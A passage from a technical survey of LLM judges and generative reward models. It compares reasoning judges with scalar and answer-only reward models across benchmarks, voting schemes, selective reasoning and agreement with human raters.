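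*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them properly. Its judge, Branch-and-Rethink, works in two turns. In the first, it selects an average of 2.5 criteria from a fixed list of nine and briefly notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. The instructions for the second turn rank the criteria differently for each type of task. For factual questions, for instance, correctness comes before clarity.

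Jiao and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward that subtracted 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a malformed trace. When they removed the format penalty, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and output only its final answer, so the penalty was needed to keep the two-turn structure.

Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RMB by 3.7 points. Keeping the second turn but not choosing criteria to focus it lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points. Most of the benefit thus came from directing the second turn at specific problems, and only about a point came from having another turn. Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three or four. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the judge starts to report errors that don't exist when it keeps rechecking.

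The 8-billion-parameter version takes 9.5 seconds per comparison on two H100 GPUs. A single-turn RM-R1 judge with 32 billion parameters takes 10.3 seconds, and a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters takes 0.015 seconds.

### Breadth and depth

A trace can grow by covering more criteria or by examining a few more thoroughly. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They split ordinary rationales into units, each consisting of a principle, a judgment based on it and a small verdict. For a "breadth" trace, they merged the units from several rationales and removed duplicates. For a "depth" trace, a model first solved the user's problem itself, then used its solution to rewrite up to three judgments.

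They trained Qwen3-8B judges on 9,000 such traces, then with GRPO on 21,000 labelled comparisons. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, separately for comparisons that depend on preference and those where one answer is objectively correct.

| Structure of the training traces | Preference: after imitation, after GRPO (%) | Correctness: after imitation, after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
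| Ordinary rationales | 68.2, 68.9 | 72.2, 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3, 71.0 | 70.2, 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9, 71.0 | 72.8, 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0, 72.6 | 73.5, 78.7 |

After imitation training, breadth helped with preferences and hurt on correctness, while depth did the reverse. Trace length doesn't explain this. The mixture was the most accurate, but its traces averaged 731 tokens, compared with 824 for breadth and 702 for depth.

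In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the answers is in English. The breadth trace includes language among its principles and rejects the English answer, whereas the depth trace covers mainly the history and picks it. In another example, a chemistry question, the breadth trace rates a wrong answer higher because that answer discusses more of the options. The depth trace works out the reaction first and finds the mistake.

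After GRPO, the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preferences, but the breadth judge was still more than 6 points behind on correctness. A judge may learn to consider another criterion more easily than it learns to solve problems that it never solved in its training traces. This would fit the earlier observation that GRPO can only reinforce behaviour the judge already shows sometimes.

The judge trained on the mixture has to select a structure for each comparison. After imitation, it used the matching structure 73% of the time. GRPO raised this to 95%, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

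More breadth isn't always better, either. When Zhang and colleagues pooled four rationales per comparison, keeping the ten most frequent principles produced better judges than keeping all of them.

### Voting over several traces

Since the judge samples its trace, developers can run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent. For an odd number of votes $n$, the majority is right with probability

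$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

With $p=0.6$ and five votes, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority would be right about 68% of the time. With 32 votes, and ties settled at random, this would rise to about 87%.

Voting improves accuracy much less in practice than it would if errors were independent. Mahan and colleagues report that, for judges trained on UltraFeedback, 32 votes added 1.6 points on held-out comparisons and 3.8 on RewardBench. For judges trained on UltraInteract, the gains were 4.6 and 4.9 points. The 1.6-point gain raised accuracy from about 72% to 74%, whereas independent errors at that level would have allowed voting to raise it above 99%.

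The errors aren't independent because all the votes come from one judge reading the same two answers. If the judge overrates detail, it will do so in most of its traces. An accuracy of 72% is an average over comparisons that the judge nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong. With many votes, accuracy approaches the share of comparisons on which a single vote is right more than half the time.

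Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time on 74% of the comparisons, and 16% of the time on the other 26%. A single vote is then right 72.2% of the time. With 32 votes, the majority is right on nearly every comparison in the first group, which adds 5.9 points, and wrong on nearly every comparison in the second, which subtracts 4.2. Accuracy rises to only 74%, close to what Mahan and colleagues observed. The larger gains after training on UltraInteract would make sense if more of the judge's errors there were slips that vary from trace to trace, such as mistakes in checking a calculation.

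Hong and colleagues also tried voting over 16 samples from the judges trained on short traces. Average accuracy on their benchmarks changed by between −0.9 and +2.1 points. On RM-Bench, 16 votes from the judge trained on QwQ's explanations reached 68.6% and used about 6,300 tokens. A single long trace from the *Think-RM* judge reached 75.1% with about 1,800 tokens. Voting only counts the conclusions of separate traces, so it can't correct an earlier step as a judge can within a long trace.

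### Reasoning only when it helps

If long traces help only on some comparisons, a judge could save compute by answering the others immediately. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* first estimates its uncertainty by giving five answers without reasoning. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several reasoning traces, and a small model trained to rate the quality of reasoning picks the best one.

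The paper measures the savings with a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, where 58% of the problems needed no reasoning by this rule.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Compute (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only when answers disagree | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning every time | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

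Selective reasoning saved 33% of the compute and 35% of the time (the paper's text claims more, but its table supports only these figures). It also raised accuracy by 3.2 points, perhaps because reasoning sometimes leads the model to change a correct first answer. Replacing the vote with the scoring model made a bigger difference, 5.6 points.

The rule suits mathematics better than pairwise judging. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ from each other, so agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses at random will produce at least four matching verdicts out of five 37.5% of the time. If a judge has a 90% chance of being wrong on a comparison, at least four of its five quick verdicts will agree on the wrong answer 92% of the time, and it will skip the reasoning that might have corrected the error.

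A model can also learn when to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) used GRPO to train a small mathematics model to choose between no, short and long reasoning with the first token of its response. Average length fell by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model solves problems rather than judging answers, but the same training could apply to judges.

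A fixed limit on length is simpler but treats easy and hard cases alike. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) applied such limits while training models to make decisions, with reasoning where needed. For its 4-billion-parameter model, a limit of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on cases where the model had previously written fewer than 512 tokens. On cases where it had written between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, and it still fell by 4.2 points with a limit of 3,072. The 27-billion-parameter model already wrote short traces and showed no clear change.

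## Accuracy on unfamiliar data compared with standard reward models

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues claimed that their generative reward models matched scalar reward models on familiar data and were far more accurate on unfamiliar data. This claim is an important part of the case for generative reward models. Later experiments with matched training data and starting models mostly support it, but the overall advantage is usually ten points or less. Written reasoning contributes most to this advantage in mathematics, code and logic.

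### The original comparison

Mahan and colleagues compared STaR-DPO, the judge that learns by contrasting right and wrong traces, with a scalar model and an answer-only judge. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same training datasets and learning rate. The reasoning judges' scores come from majority votes over 32 traces.

| Model | Trained on UltraFeedback: familiar (%) | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench (%) | Trained on UltraInteract: familiar (%) | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench, reasoning items (%) |
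|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reasoning judge | 67.8 | 75.2 or 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74 | about 75 (estimate) | about 94 | below 50 |
| Answer-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The estimate for the scalar model comes from the paper's abstract, which gives an advantage of 10–45% over scalar models on unfamiliar data. These percentages appear to be relative, because the abstract's 9–31% gains over the untrained judge on familiar data match the relative increases from 67.8 to 73.9 (9%) and from 68.8 to 90.2 (31%). If so, the scalar model scored about 75% on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and about 55% after training on UltraInteract. The 45% advantage would be about 25 percentage points.

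The paper gives two RewardBench scores for the untrained judge, 75.2% and 77.8%, without explaining the difference. One may come from single traces and the other from votes over several traces. Training on UltraFeedback improved the judge by about 7 points if the lower score is the right baseline, or about 4 if the higher one is.

After training on UltraInteract, the scalar model scored below 50% on the reasoning items, worse than guessing. This means it had learned some cue that led it to prefer wrong answers in the new data. The cue may have been layout. If the training data had led the model to associate boxed results with mistakes, it would mark down RewardBench's correct mathematics answers, which are boxed. Mahan and colleagues don't report which cue it used.

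STaR-DPO's 3-point lead over the answer-only judge after training on UltraFeedback depends on voting. With a single trace, STaR-DPO scored between 78.3% and 79.2% over its three rounds of training, about the same as the answer-only judge's 78.9%. The lead also comes mostly from safety, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. If RewardBench's four categories count equally, this difference accounts for more than 2 of the 3 points.

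After training on UltraInteract, the lead on reasoning items is 16 points. Voting can't explain that much, because it raised STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score by only about 5 points in the last round, from 74.4% to 79.2%. On the other RewardBench categories, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, 3 points below the untrained judge. So training on mathematics, code and logic carried over to new problems of that kind but somewhat reduced accuracy elsewhere.

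### What could cause the difference

Unlike a scalar model, STaR-DPO reads both answers together and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict through the language model's existing output layer. Its training may also change the pretrained model less, preserving more of the model's knowledge about other tasks.

The answer-only judge helps to separate these explanations, because it has the generative format but writes no reasoning. It is also closer to a scalar model than its name suggests. Let $h$ be the model's internal state at the last token. A scalar model multiplies $h$ by the weights $u$ of its new layer, while an answer-only judge uses the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ with which the language model already scores the tokens "A" and "B":

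$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y),\qquad \log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=(w_A-w_B)\cdot h(x,y_1,y_2)$$

If "A" and "B" are the only options, the probability of "A" is $\sigma$ of the second expression. Training the judge to output the correct letter therefore minimizes a loss of the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. The remaining differences are that the last layer has a different starting point, the prompt contains instructions, and $h$ now depends on both answers.

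### Answer-only judges and scalar models

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models and answer-only judges on the same 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, using Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scalar models were 2.5 to 3 points better on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, but the answer-only judges were about 6 points better on RewardBench. On a second unfamiliar test, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the judges were better by 4.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 3 billion.

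Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar model overfits because its task is too simple for a well-trained language model. The judge has to process instructions and two answers in one sequence, which makes the examples more varied and harder to fit. This would explain why the scalar models did better on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit from the generative format in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Their generative models read one answer at a time and scored it by the probability of "Yes", as in *Generative Verifiers* but without a reasoning trace. On mathematics and code, scalar models averaged 62.1% accuracy and generative models 61.6%. On UltraFeedback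 answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, scalar models averaged 66.5% and generative models 66.6%.

Razin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,000 mathematics comparisons. This time, the generative models were more accurate than the scalar models on general requests and code (56.3% compared with 50.5%), though neither score is far above chance. The scalar models were more accurate on a different set of mathematics problems (98.8% compared with 91.8%).

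Their theory helps to explain why the two kinds of model can behave so similarly. Suppose that training updates only the last layer of a scalar model. After one step on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big)$$

The new answer's score therefore rises if the model's internal state for it resembles the state for the chosen answer more than the state for the rejected one. How well the model generalizes depends mainly on which answers the pretrained language model represents as similar. Razin and colleagues extend this analysis to generative models that answer "Yes" or "No" and find much the same result.

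The paper's main subject is a third kind of reward model, the implicit reward model, which is made by training a language model with DPO. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made that answer, so the score depends on the exact words. In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, then paraphrased both. Scalar and generative models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. This weakness doesn't necessarily apply to STaR-DPO because, although that judge is also trained with DPO, it is trained on traces and gives its verdict as text instead of comparing the probabilities of the answers.

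*GRAM-R²*, by Wang and colleagues, provides another comparison, with scalar and answer-only baselines trained on the same labels. The table shows all the experiments' results on unfamiliar data. Both models in each row had the same training data and starting model.

| Experiment | Answers read by the generative model | Test | Scalar (%) | Answer-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Both together | RewardBench | about 75 (estimate) | 78.9 |
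| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM*, 8B | Both together | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM*, 3B | Both together | RewardBench | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM-R²*, 8B | Both together | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM-R²*, 3B | Both together | RM-Bench | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Razin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | One at a time | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 |
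| Razin and colleagues, mathematics | One at a time | General requests and code | 50.5 | 56.3 |

The answer-only judge was better in every experiment where it read both answers together. Direct comparison may explain this, since a judge can look for the point on which two answers differ, while a scalar model has to score each answer without seeing the other. But it can't be the only factor, because Mahan and colleagues found that PairRM, a reward model that reads both answers together but doesn't give its verdict as text, did worse on RewardBench than their answer-only judge. The amount of training data may also matter. Razin and colleagues used 1/200 as much as the *GRAM* experiment, and a benefit of the format might appear only with more.

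### What the written reasoning adds

Reasoning makes an untrained judge much more accurate. In experiments by Mahan and colleagues, the untrained Llama model scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it had to answer immediately and 75.2% when it could reason first. Training on UltraFeedback labels alone raised the answer-only judge to 78.9%, which more than made up for the missing trace, at least for general requests.

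The Critique-out-Loud experiments described earlier are a cleaner test because they added written critiques to scalar models and kept the preference data the same. But the gain of about 5 to 6 points may come partly from first training those models to imitate critiques written by a much larger model.

*GRAM-R²* reports headline gains on RM-Bench of 10.1 points over the scalar model and 6.9 over the answer-only judge, using 16 votes. With one trace, the gains are 9.7 and 6.5 points. The table separates these gains by task type for the 8-billion-parameter models.

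| Test | Scalar (%) | Answer-only (%) | *GRAM-R²*, one trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 70.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 78.3 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 88.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 67.1 | 69.4 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 74.4 | 76.9 | 81.0 |

Moving from a scalar reward model to an answer-only judge raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points in every row. Adding written reasoning raised it by another 14 points on JudgeBench's reasoning problems and 9 on mathematics, but by only about 1 on chat and not at all on knowledge. This makes sense if the main benefit of a trace is that it lets the judge work through a problem, since writing more doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

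The second step includes more than reasoning, though. The *GRAM-R²* judge also trained on 1.5 million comparisons without human labels, using rationales written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A Llama judge that learns mathematics from those rationales may improve because Qwen is better at mathematics. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an answer-only judge trained on the same extra comparisons, with the labels but not the rationales, which would show how much the rationales themselves contribute.

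### HelpSteer3 by category

In the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern using human preferences. They trained both kinds of model on the same data, but the scalar models started from Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning judges from Nemotron Super 49B. The table shows RM-Bench results for models trained on the full dataset and for models trained only on its non-English part, which produced the best scalar model on this test.

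| RM-Bench category | Full data: scalar (%) | Full data: reasoning (%) | Multilingual part: scalar (%) | Multilingual part: reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Overall | 78.5 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 84.2 |

The reasoning judges were 8 to 10 points better in mathematics and code. They were slightly worse on safety, and on chat they were either level or 9 points behind. Since Nemotron had already learned to reason before it became a judge, some of the gain in mathematics and code must be due to the starting model. The project's only comparison with both the data and the starting model held fixed used the unsuccessful reasoning judge trained from Llama, described earlier. The scalar model did better in that comparison, though the judge's reward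 may have been the cause.

Reasoning also didn't make the judges more resistant to superficial features. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse answer is longer or has more formatting than the better one, the scalar model trained on the full dataset scored 71.9% and the reasoning judge 71.2%. With the multilingual part, the scores were 80.0% and 75.1%.

The choice of training data had a much larger effect on this sensitivity to length. Wang and colleagues tested the models on pairs of short correct and short incorrect answers, then replaced the incorrect answers with longer versions. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% for the scalar model trained on English data, but only from 84.7% to 78.3% for the one trained on the multilingual part. A scalar model can therefore be fairly robust to length if its training data don't teach it to prefer long answers.

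### Staying close to the starting model

In experiments by Mahan and colleagues, training made some judges worse on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, the answer-only judge scored 6 points below the untrained Llama judge on reasoning items, and the scalar model scored far lower still. Of the three trained models, only STaR-DPO outscored the untrained judge, but it was also the least accurate on familiar data, at 90.2% compared with about 94% for the other two. This may be because STaR-DPO changed the model less during training.

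The form of the loss makes this plausible. With the $\beta$ that Mahan and colleagues chose, STaR-DPO's loss levels off after fairly small changes from the starting model, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss has no such reference point and keeps falling as the gap between scores widens. Judges trained on hindsight rationales lost some of their earlier abilities, so writing traces doesn't guarantee that a judge keeps them. But Mahan and colleagues didn't measure how far each model had moved from its starting point, so this explanation remains a guess.

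Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test in the *GRAM* paper, where they tried two ways to limit what the models forgot. They froze some of the model's weights in one variant. In the other, which they used only for scalar models, they added a loss for writing ordinary answers so that the model had to keep its ability to generate text.

| Model | 8B: familiar (%) | 8B: RewardBench (%) | 3B: familiar (%) | 3B: RewardBench (%) |
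|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Scalar, some weights frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| Scalar, with a loss for writing answers | 72.7 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Answer-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Answer-only, some weights frozen | 65.4 | 82.6 | 63.7 | 76.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, the results support the idea that preserving the starting model helps. Adding a loss for writing answers to the scalar model closed more than half of its gap with the answer-only judge on RewardBench, and freezing weights improved the answer-only judge by 2.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, all three changes lowered the scores. A smaller model may need to change more of its weights to learn the task. At both sizes, the answer-only judge stayed ahead of every scalar variant, so preserving the starting model explains at most part of the generative format's advantage.

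### Training on answers without labels

GRAM, the judge that Wang and colleagues propose, doesn't write any reasoning. It first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then learns to predict which of two answers people prefer.

The second stage uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct letter at 0.9 instead of 1. If $d$ is the gap between the model's scores for the correct letter and the wrong one, Wang and colleagues show that the loss becomes

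$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(d)+0.1\,d$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on wide gaps. The loss is lowest at $\sigma(d)=0.9$, where the gap $d$ is about 2.2, and rises as the gap widens further. This keeps the judge from becoming extremely confident about its training examples. Label smoothing alone raised the answer-only judge's RewardBench score by less than one point.

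With both stages, GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench at 8 billion parameters and 83.6% at 3 billion, about 5 points more than the plain answer-only judges. The larger model also beat the 81.9% that STaR-DPO reached with 32 votes from the same Llama model, but GRAM had over six times as many labelled comparisons, so its method isn't necessarily better. Its scores do show that a judge can generalize well to RewardBench without writing a trace.

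Wang and colleagues also tested how well the reward models chose from larger sets of answers. For each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B generated up to 244 answers and each reward model picked the best. An "oracle" reward model, trained on data similar to AlpacaEval's, then scored the picks. The scalar models' picks scored well with a reward model trained on the same kind of data as they were, but less well with the oracle. The oracle's scores for the baseline models' picks began to fall once those models chose from more than about 50 answers, because a larger set contains more answers that a model mistakenly rates highly. GRAM largely avoided this decline.

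Developers who have some labels for the new task can also adapt an existing judge. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000. In another experiment, with 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, a model that skipped the first stage of training, where it practises writing answers, scored 56.5%. A first stage with no summaries raised this to 67.4%, and one with only summaries raised it to 74.7%. So this practice helps on a new task even when the answers are of a different kind, but similar answers help more.

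### Published models side by side

Comparisons of published reward models cover more systems, but the models differ in data, starting model and method at once. Jiao and colleagues collected results for many of these models when they evaluated Branch-and-Rethink, the two-turn judge. The table combines some of their results for scalar models with the scores of the RM-R1 reasoning judges from the earlier section on reinforcement learning. The last column is the plain average.

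| Model | Type | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B reward | Scalar | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an instruction model | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a model distilled from R1 | Reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
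| RM-R1 32B, from an instruction model | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The small reasoning judges had no overall advantage over scalar models of similar size. One was level with them and the other was nearly 5 points behind. Both did better than the scalar models on RM-Bench and worse on RewardBench. The 32-billion-parameter judge was clearly ahead on average, though the 27-billion-parameter scalar model beat it on RewardBench. Perhaps small models make too many mistakes in their traces for reasoning to improve their overall accuracy.

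These scalar models are also weak baselines by later standards. The best scalar model from HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 14 points more than any scalar model in the table. It is larger, with 70 billion parameters, but size is not the only reason. Wang and colleagues trained scalar models from the same Llama model, changing only the training data, and their scores ranged from 73.5% to 82.4%. This 9-point range is about as large as the gain that *GRAM-R²* reports over its scalar baseline. Readers can therefore easily mistake better data for a better method when the comparison is with an old scalar model.

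The same problem affects newer work. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang and colleagues took JudgeBench scores for several baselines from the 2025 paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent series of scalar models, but the Skywork scalar models they include are the older ones from 2024. Their own scalar baselines, trained on the same labels as their judge, are more informative than either Skywork series.

### Compute and the choice of tests

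A trace takes more than a hundred times the compute of a scalar score, and 32 votes multiply this again. None of the comparisons described here controls for this difference by giving the scalar model similar compute, for instance by averaging the scores of several scalar models or using a much larger one. With the HelpSteer3 judges, 32 votes raised the best RM-Bench score from 84.2% to 85.5% and the best JudgeBench score from 75.1% to 78.6%. The best scalar models scored 82.4% and 73.7%, respectively, with a single pass for each answer.

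The choice of tests also favours reasoning. Mathematics and code make up half of RM-Bench's categories, and every JudgeBench question has an objectively correct answer. In the HelpSteer3 results for the full dataset, the reasoning judge led by 4.2 points overall, but its average over chat and safety was slightly lower than the scalar model's. An advantage on these benchmarks may therefore not carry over to judging conversation or creative writing.

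Unfamiliar test data can also be labeled by a different standard of quality than the training data. A scalar model that Wang and colleagues trained only on HelpSteer3's code comparisons scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code problems and 54.8% on JudgeBench's. They suspect the scores were low because their annotators also considered comments and coding style, while correctness is the only criterion in both benchmarks. So the model may have learned its annotators' preferences well despite its low scores. A reasoning judge that falls back on checking correctness would do better on such a test, even if it had learned less about those preferences.

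Some test questions may have been in the models' training data. RM-Bench, for example, takes its code problems from HumanEvalPack, a public collection that any recent language model could have been pretrained on. A judge that has memorized a solution can write it out in its trace and compare the answers with it, so this overlap may help reasoning judges more than scalar models.

In *GRAM-R²*, the scalar baseline with 3 billion parameters scored 86.0% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. The best of HelpSteer3's 70-billion-parameter scalar models scored 74.0%, and GPT-4o, as a prompted judge, scored 50.6%. Such a small model's lead is unlikely to come from greater knowledge. Its training data, a million comparisons from several open datasets, may overlap with the test, or the papers may have scored the test differently. Either problem would similarly affect the scalar and generative models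 trained on those labels, so comparisons within *GRAM-R²* are safer than comparisons with scores from other papers.

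## Agreement of verdicts with human raters

Papers on judges often use "human preferences" for labels from different sources, and a judge can agree well with one kind of label but poorly with another. For HelpSteer3, paid annotators compared answers directly. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) uses the votes that Reddit readers gave to short stories. In curated benchmarks such as RM-Bench, the developers know which answer is better. In UltraFeedback, a language model supplied the labels.

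In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues ran several published models on seven tests. The table sorts the results for two of these models by kind of label. RM-R1 is a reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, and UltraRM is an older scalar model with 13 billion.

| Test | Source of the labels | RM-R1 (%) | UltraRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Known better answer | 81.1 | 57.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Known better answer | 65.3 | 53.1 |
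| HREF (following instructions) | Direct human comparison | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| SCAN-HPD (general requests) | Direct human comparison | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | Direct human comparison | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| WQ-LMArena (writing) | Votes by users of a chatbot comparison site | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| LitBench (stories) | Votes by Reddit readers | 65.1 | 69.8 |

The reasoning judge leads by 24 and 12 points on the curated tests and by 2 to 7 points on direct human comparisons. On votes it is level or behind. The two models differ in age, data and starting model, so we can't isolate the effect of reasoning from these scores. But every row compares the same two models, so an advantage on curated pairs is a poor predictor of agreement with people.

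### GPT-4's labels and the claim of 2024

Mahan and colleagues wrote that their method leads to "synthetic preference labels matching human preference judgments". They tested their STaR-DPO judge on general requests using held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, where it agreed with GPT-4's preferences 73.9% of the time. Neither this test nor their others, on UltraInteract and RewardBench, directly measures how often the judge agrees with a person who compares two answers.

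Their comparison between methods still stands, because all the models learned from the same labels. But agreement with GPT-4 carries over to people only in part. Suppose a judge agrees with GPT-4 with probability $a$, GPT-4 agrees with people with probability $b$, and the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated. The judge then agrees with people with probability

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

The second term covers the cases where two disagreements cancel out. *Self-Taught Evaluators* reports that GPT-4 matched human experts on 79.1% of MT-Bench votes. With $a=0.739$ and $b=0.791$, the result is about 64%. This is only a rough illustration, since the two figures come from different questions.

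The disagreements may also be systematic. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. A judge trained on GPT-4's labels can pick up the same preference, and a test that uses GPT-4's labels would count that preference as accuracy.

### Self-Taught Evaluators on three tests

The judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators* learned only from constructed pairs. Wang and colleagues tested it on one largely curated benchmark and two sets of human labels, MT-Bench and HelpSteer2. For MT-Bench, they left out ties and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. For HelpSteer2, annotators had rated each answer on several attributes, and the answer with the higher total counted as better. In the last column, a verdict is right only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders.

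| Round | RewardBench (%) | MT-Bench (%) | HelpSteer2, average of both orders (%) | HelpSteer2, right in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.4 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 60.6 |

Over five rounds, accuracy rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench and by 5.5 on HelpSteer2, but agreement with the experts on MT-Bench rose by only 1.1. That gain is uncertain because the MT-Bench score fell by 1.4 points in the fourth round and recovered in the fifth.

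The difference is partly due to what the tests cover. Nearly all of the RewardBench gain came from hard chat and safety, and MT-Bench has no safety category. Its eight categories are writing, roleplay, extraction, science, humanities, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

RewardBench's hard chat pairs also resemble the judge's training data. Many come from LLMBar, a test of instruction following. In LLMBar, as in the training pairs, the worse answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. In MT-Bench and HelpSteer2, both answers respond to the actual request, and the judge has to compare their quality as a person would.

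The untrained judge also had less room to improve on MT-Bench. At 77.8%, it was already within 1.3 points of GPT-4. A majority vote over 32 samples brought the trained judge to 79.5%, slightly above GPT-4.

The two HelpSteer2 columns together show how often the judge was wrong in both orders, because average accuracy equals the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its verdict changes with the order. The untrained judge changed its verdict on 18.0% of pairs and was wrong both times on 25.5%. After the fifth round of training, these shares were 20.8% and 18.6%. Training therefore cut consistently wrong verdicts by about 7 percentage points, while consistently right verdicts rose by about 4 points and unstable ones by about 3. Some of this instability may have nothing to do with the order, because the judge sampled its traces at random.

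Wang and colleagues also trained a judge on HelpSteer2's human labels. It reached 87.0% on RewardBench after four rounds, slightly less than the judge trained on synthetic pairs. A judge can evidently score well on RewardBench without being trained on human preferences.

Judges trained partly on human labels can still improve less on human-labelled tests than on curated ones. Li and colleagues also trained two judges with GRPO on their full mixture of comparisons, which includes human labels from HelpSteer3 and 6,000 pairs from LitBench's training set. Averaged over the two curated tests in the first table, Gemma3-12B gained 9.1 points and Qwen3-4B gained 6.9. Over the five tests with human labels or votes, Gemma gained 2.4 points and Qwen about 1.5. Even on LitBench, Gemma lost 0.4 points and Qwen gained 0.6.

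### The limit set by disagreement among people

Human raters sometimes disagree with each other, and when they do, no judge can agree with all of them. According to Mahan and colleagues, the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agree with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as experts agree with each other.

Agreement between two people isn't quite the upper limit for a judge, though. An ideal judge would always pick the answer that most people prefer, and a single rater sometimes departs from the majority. How often the ideal judge matches one rater depends on how the disagreement is spread. Take two extreme cases in which two raters agree 80% of the time:

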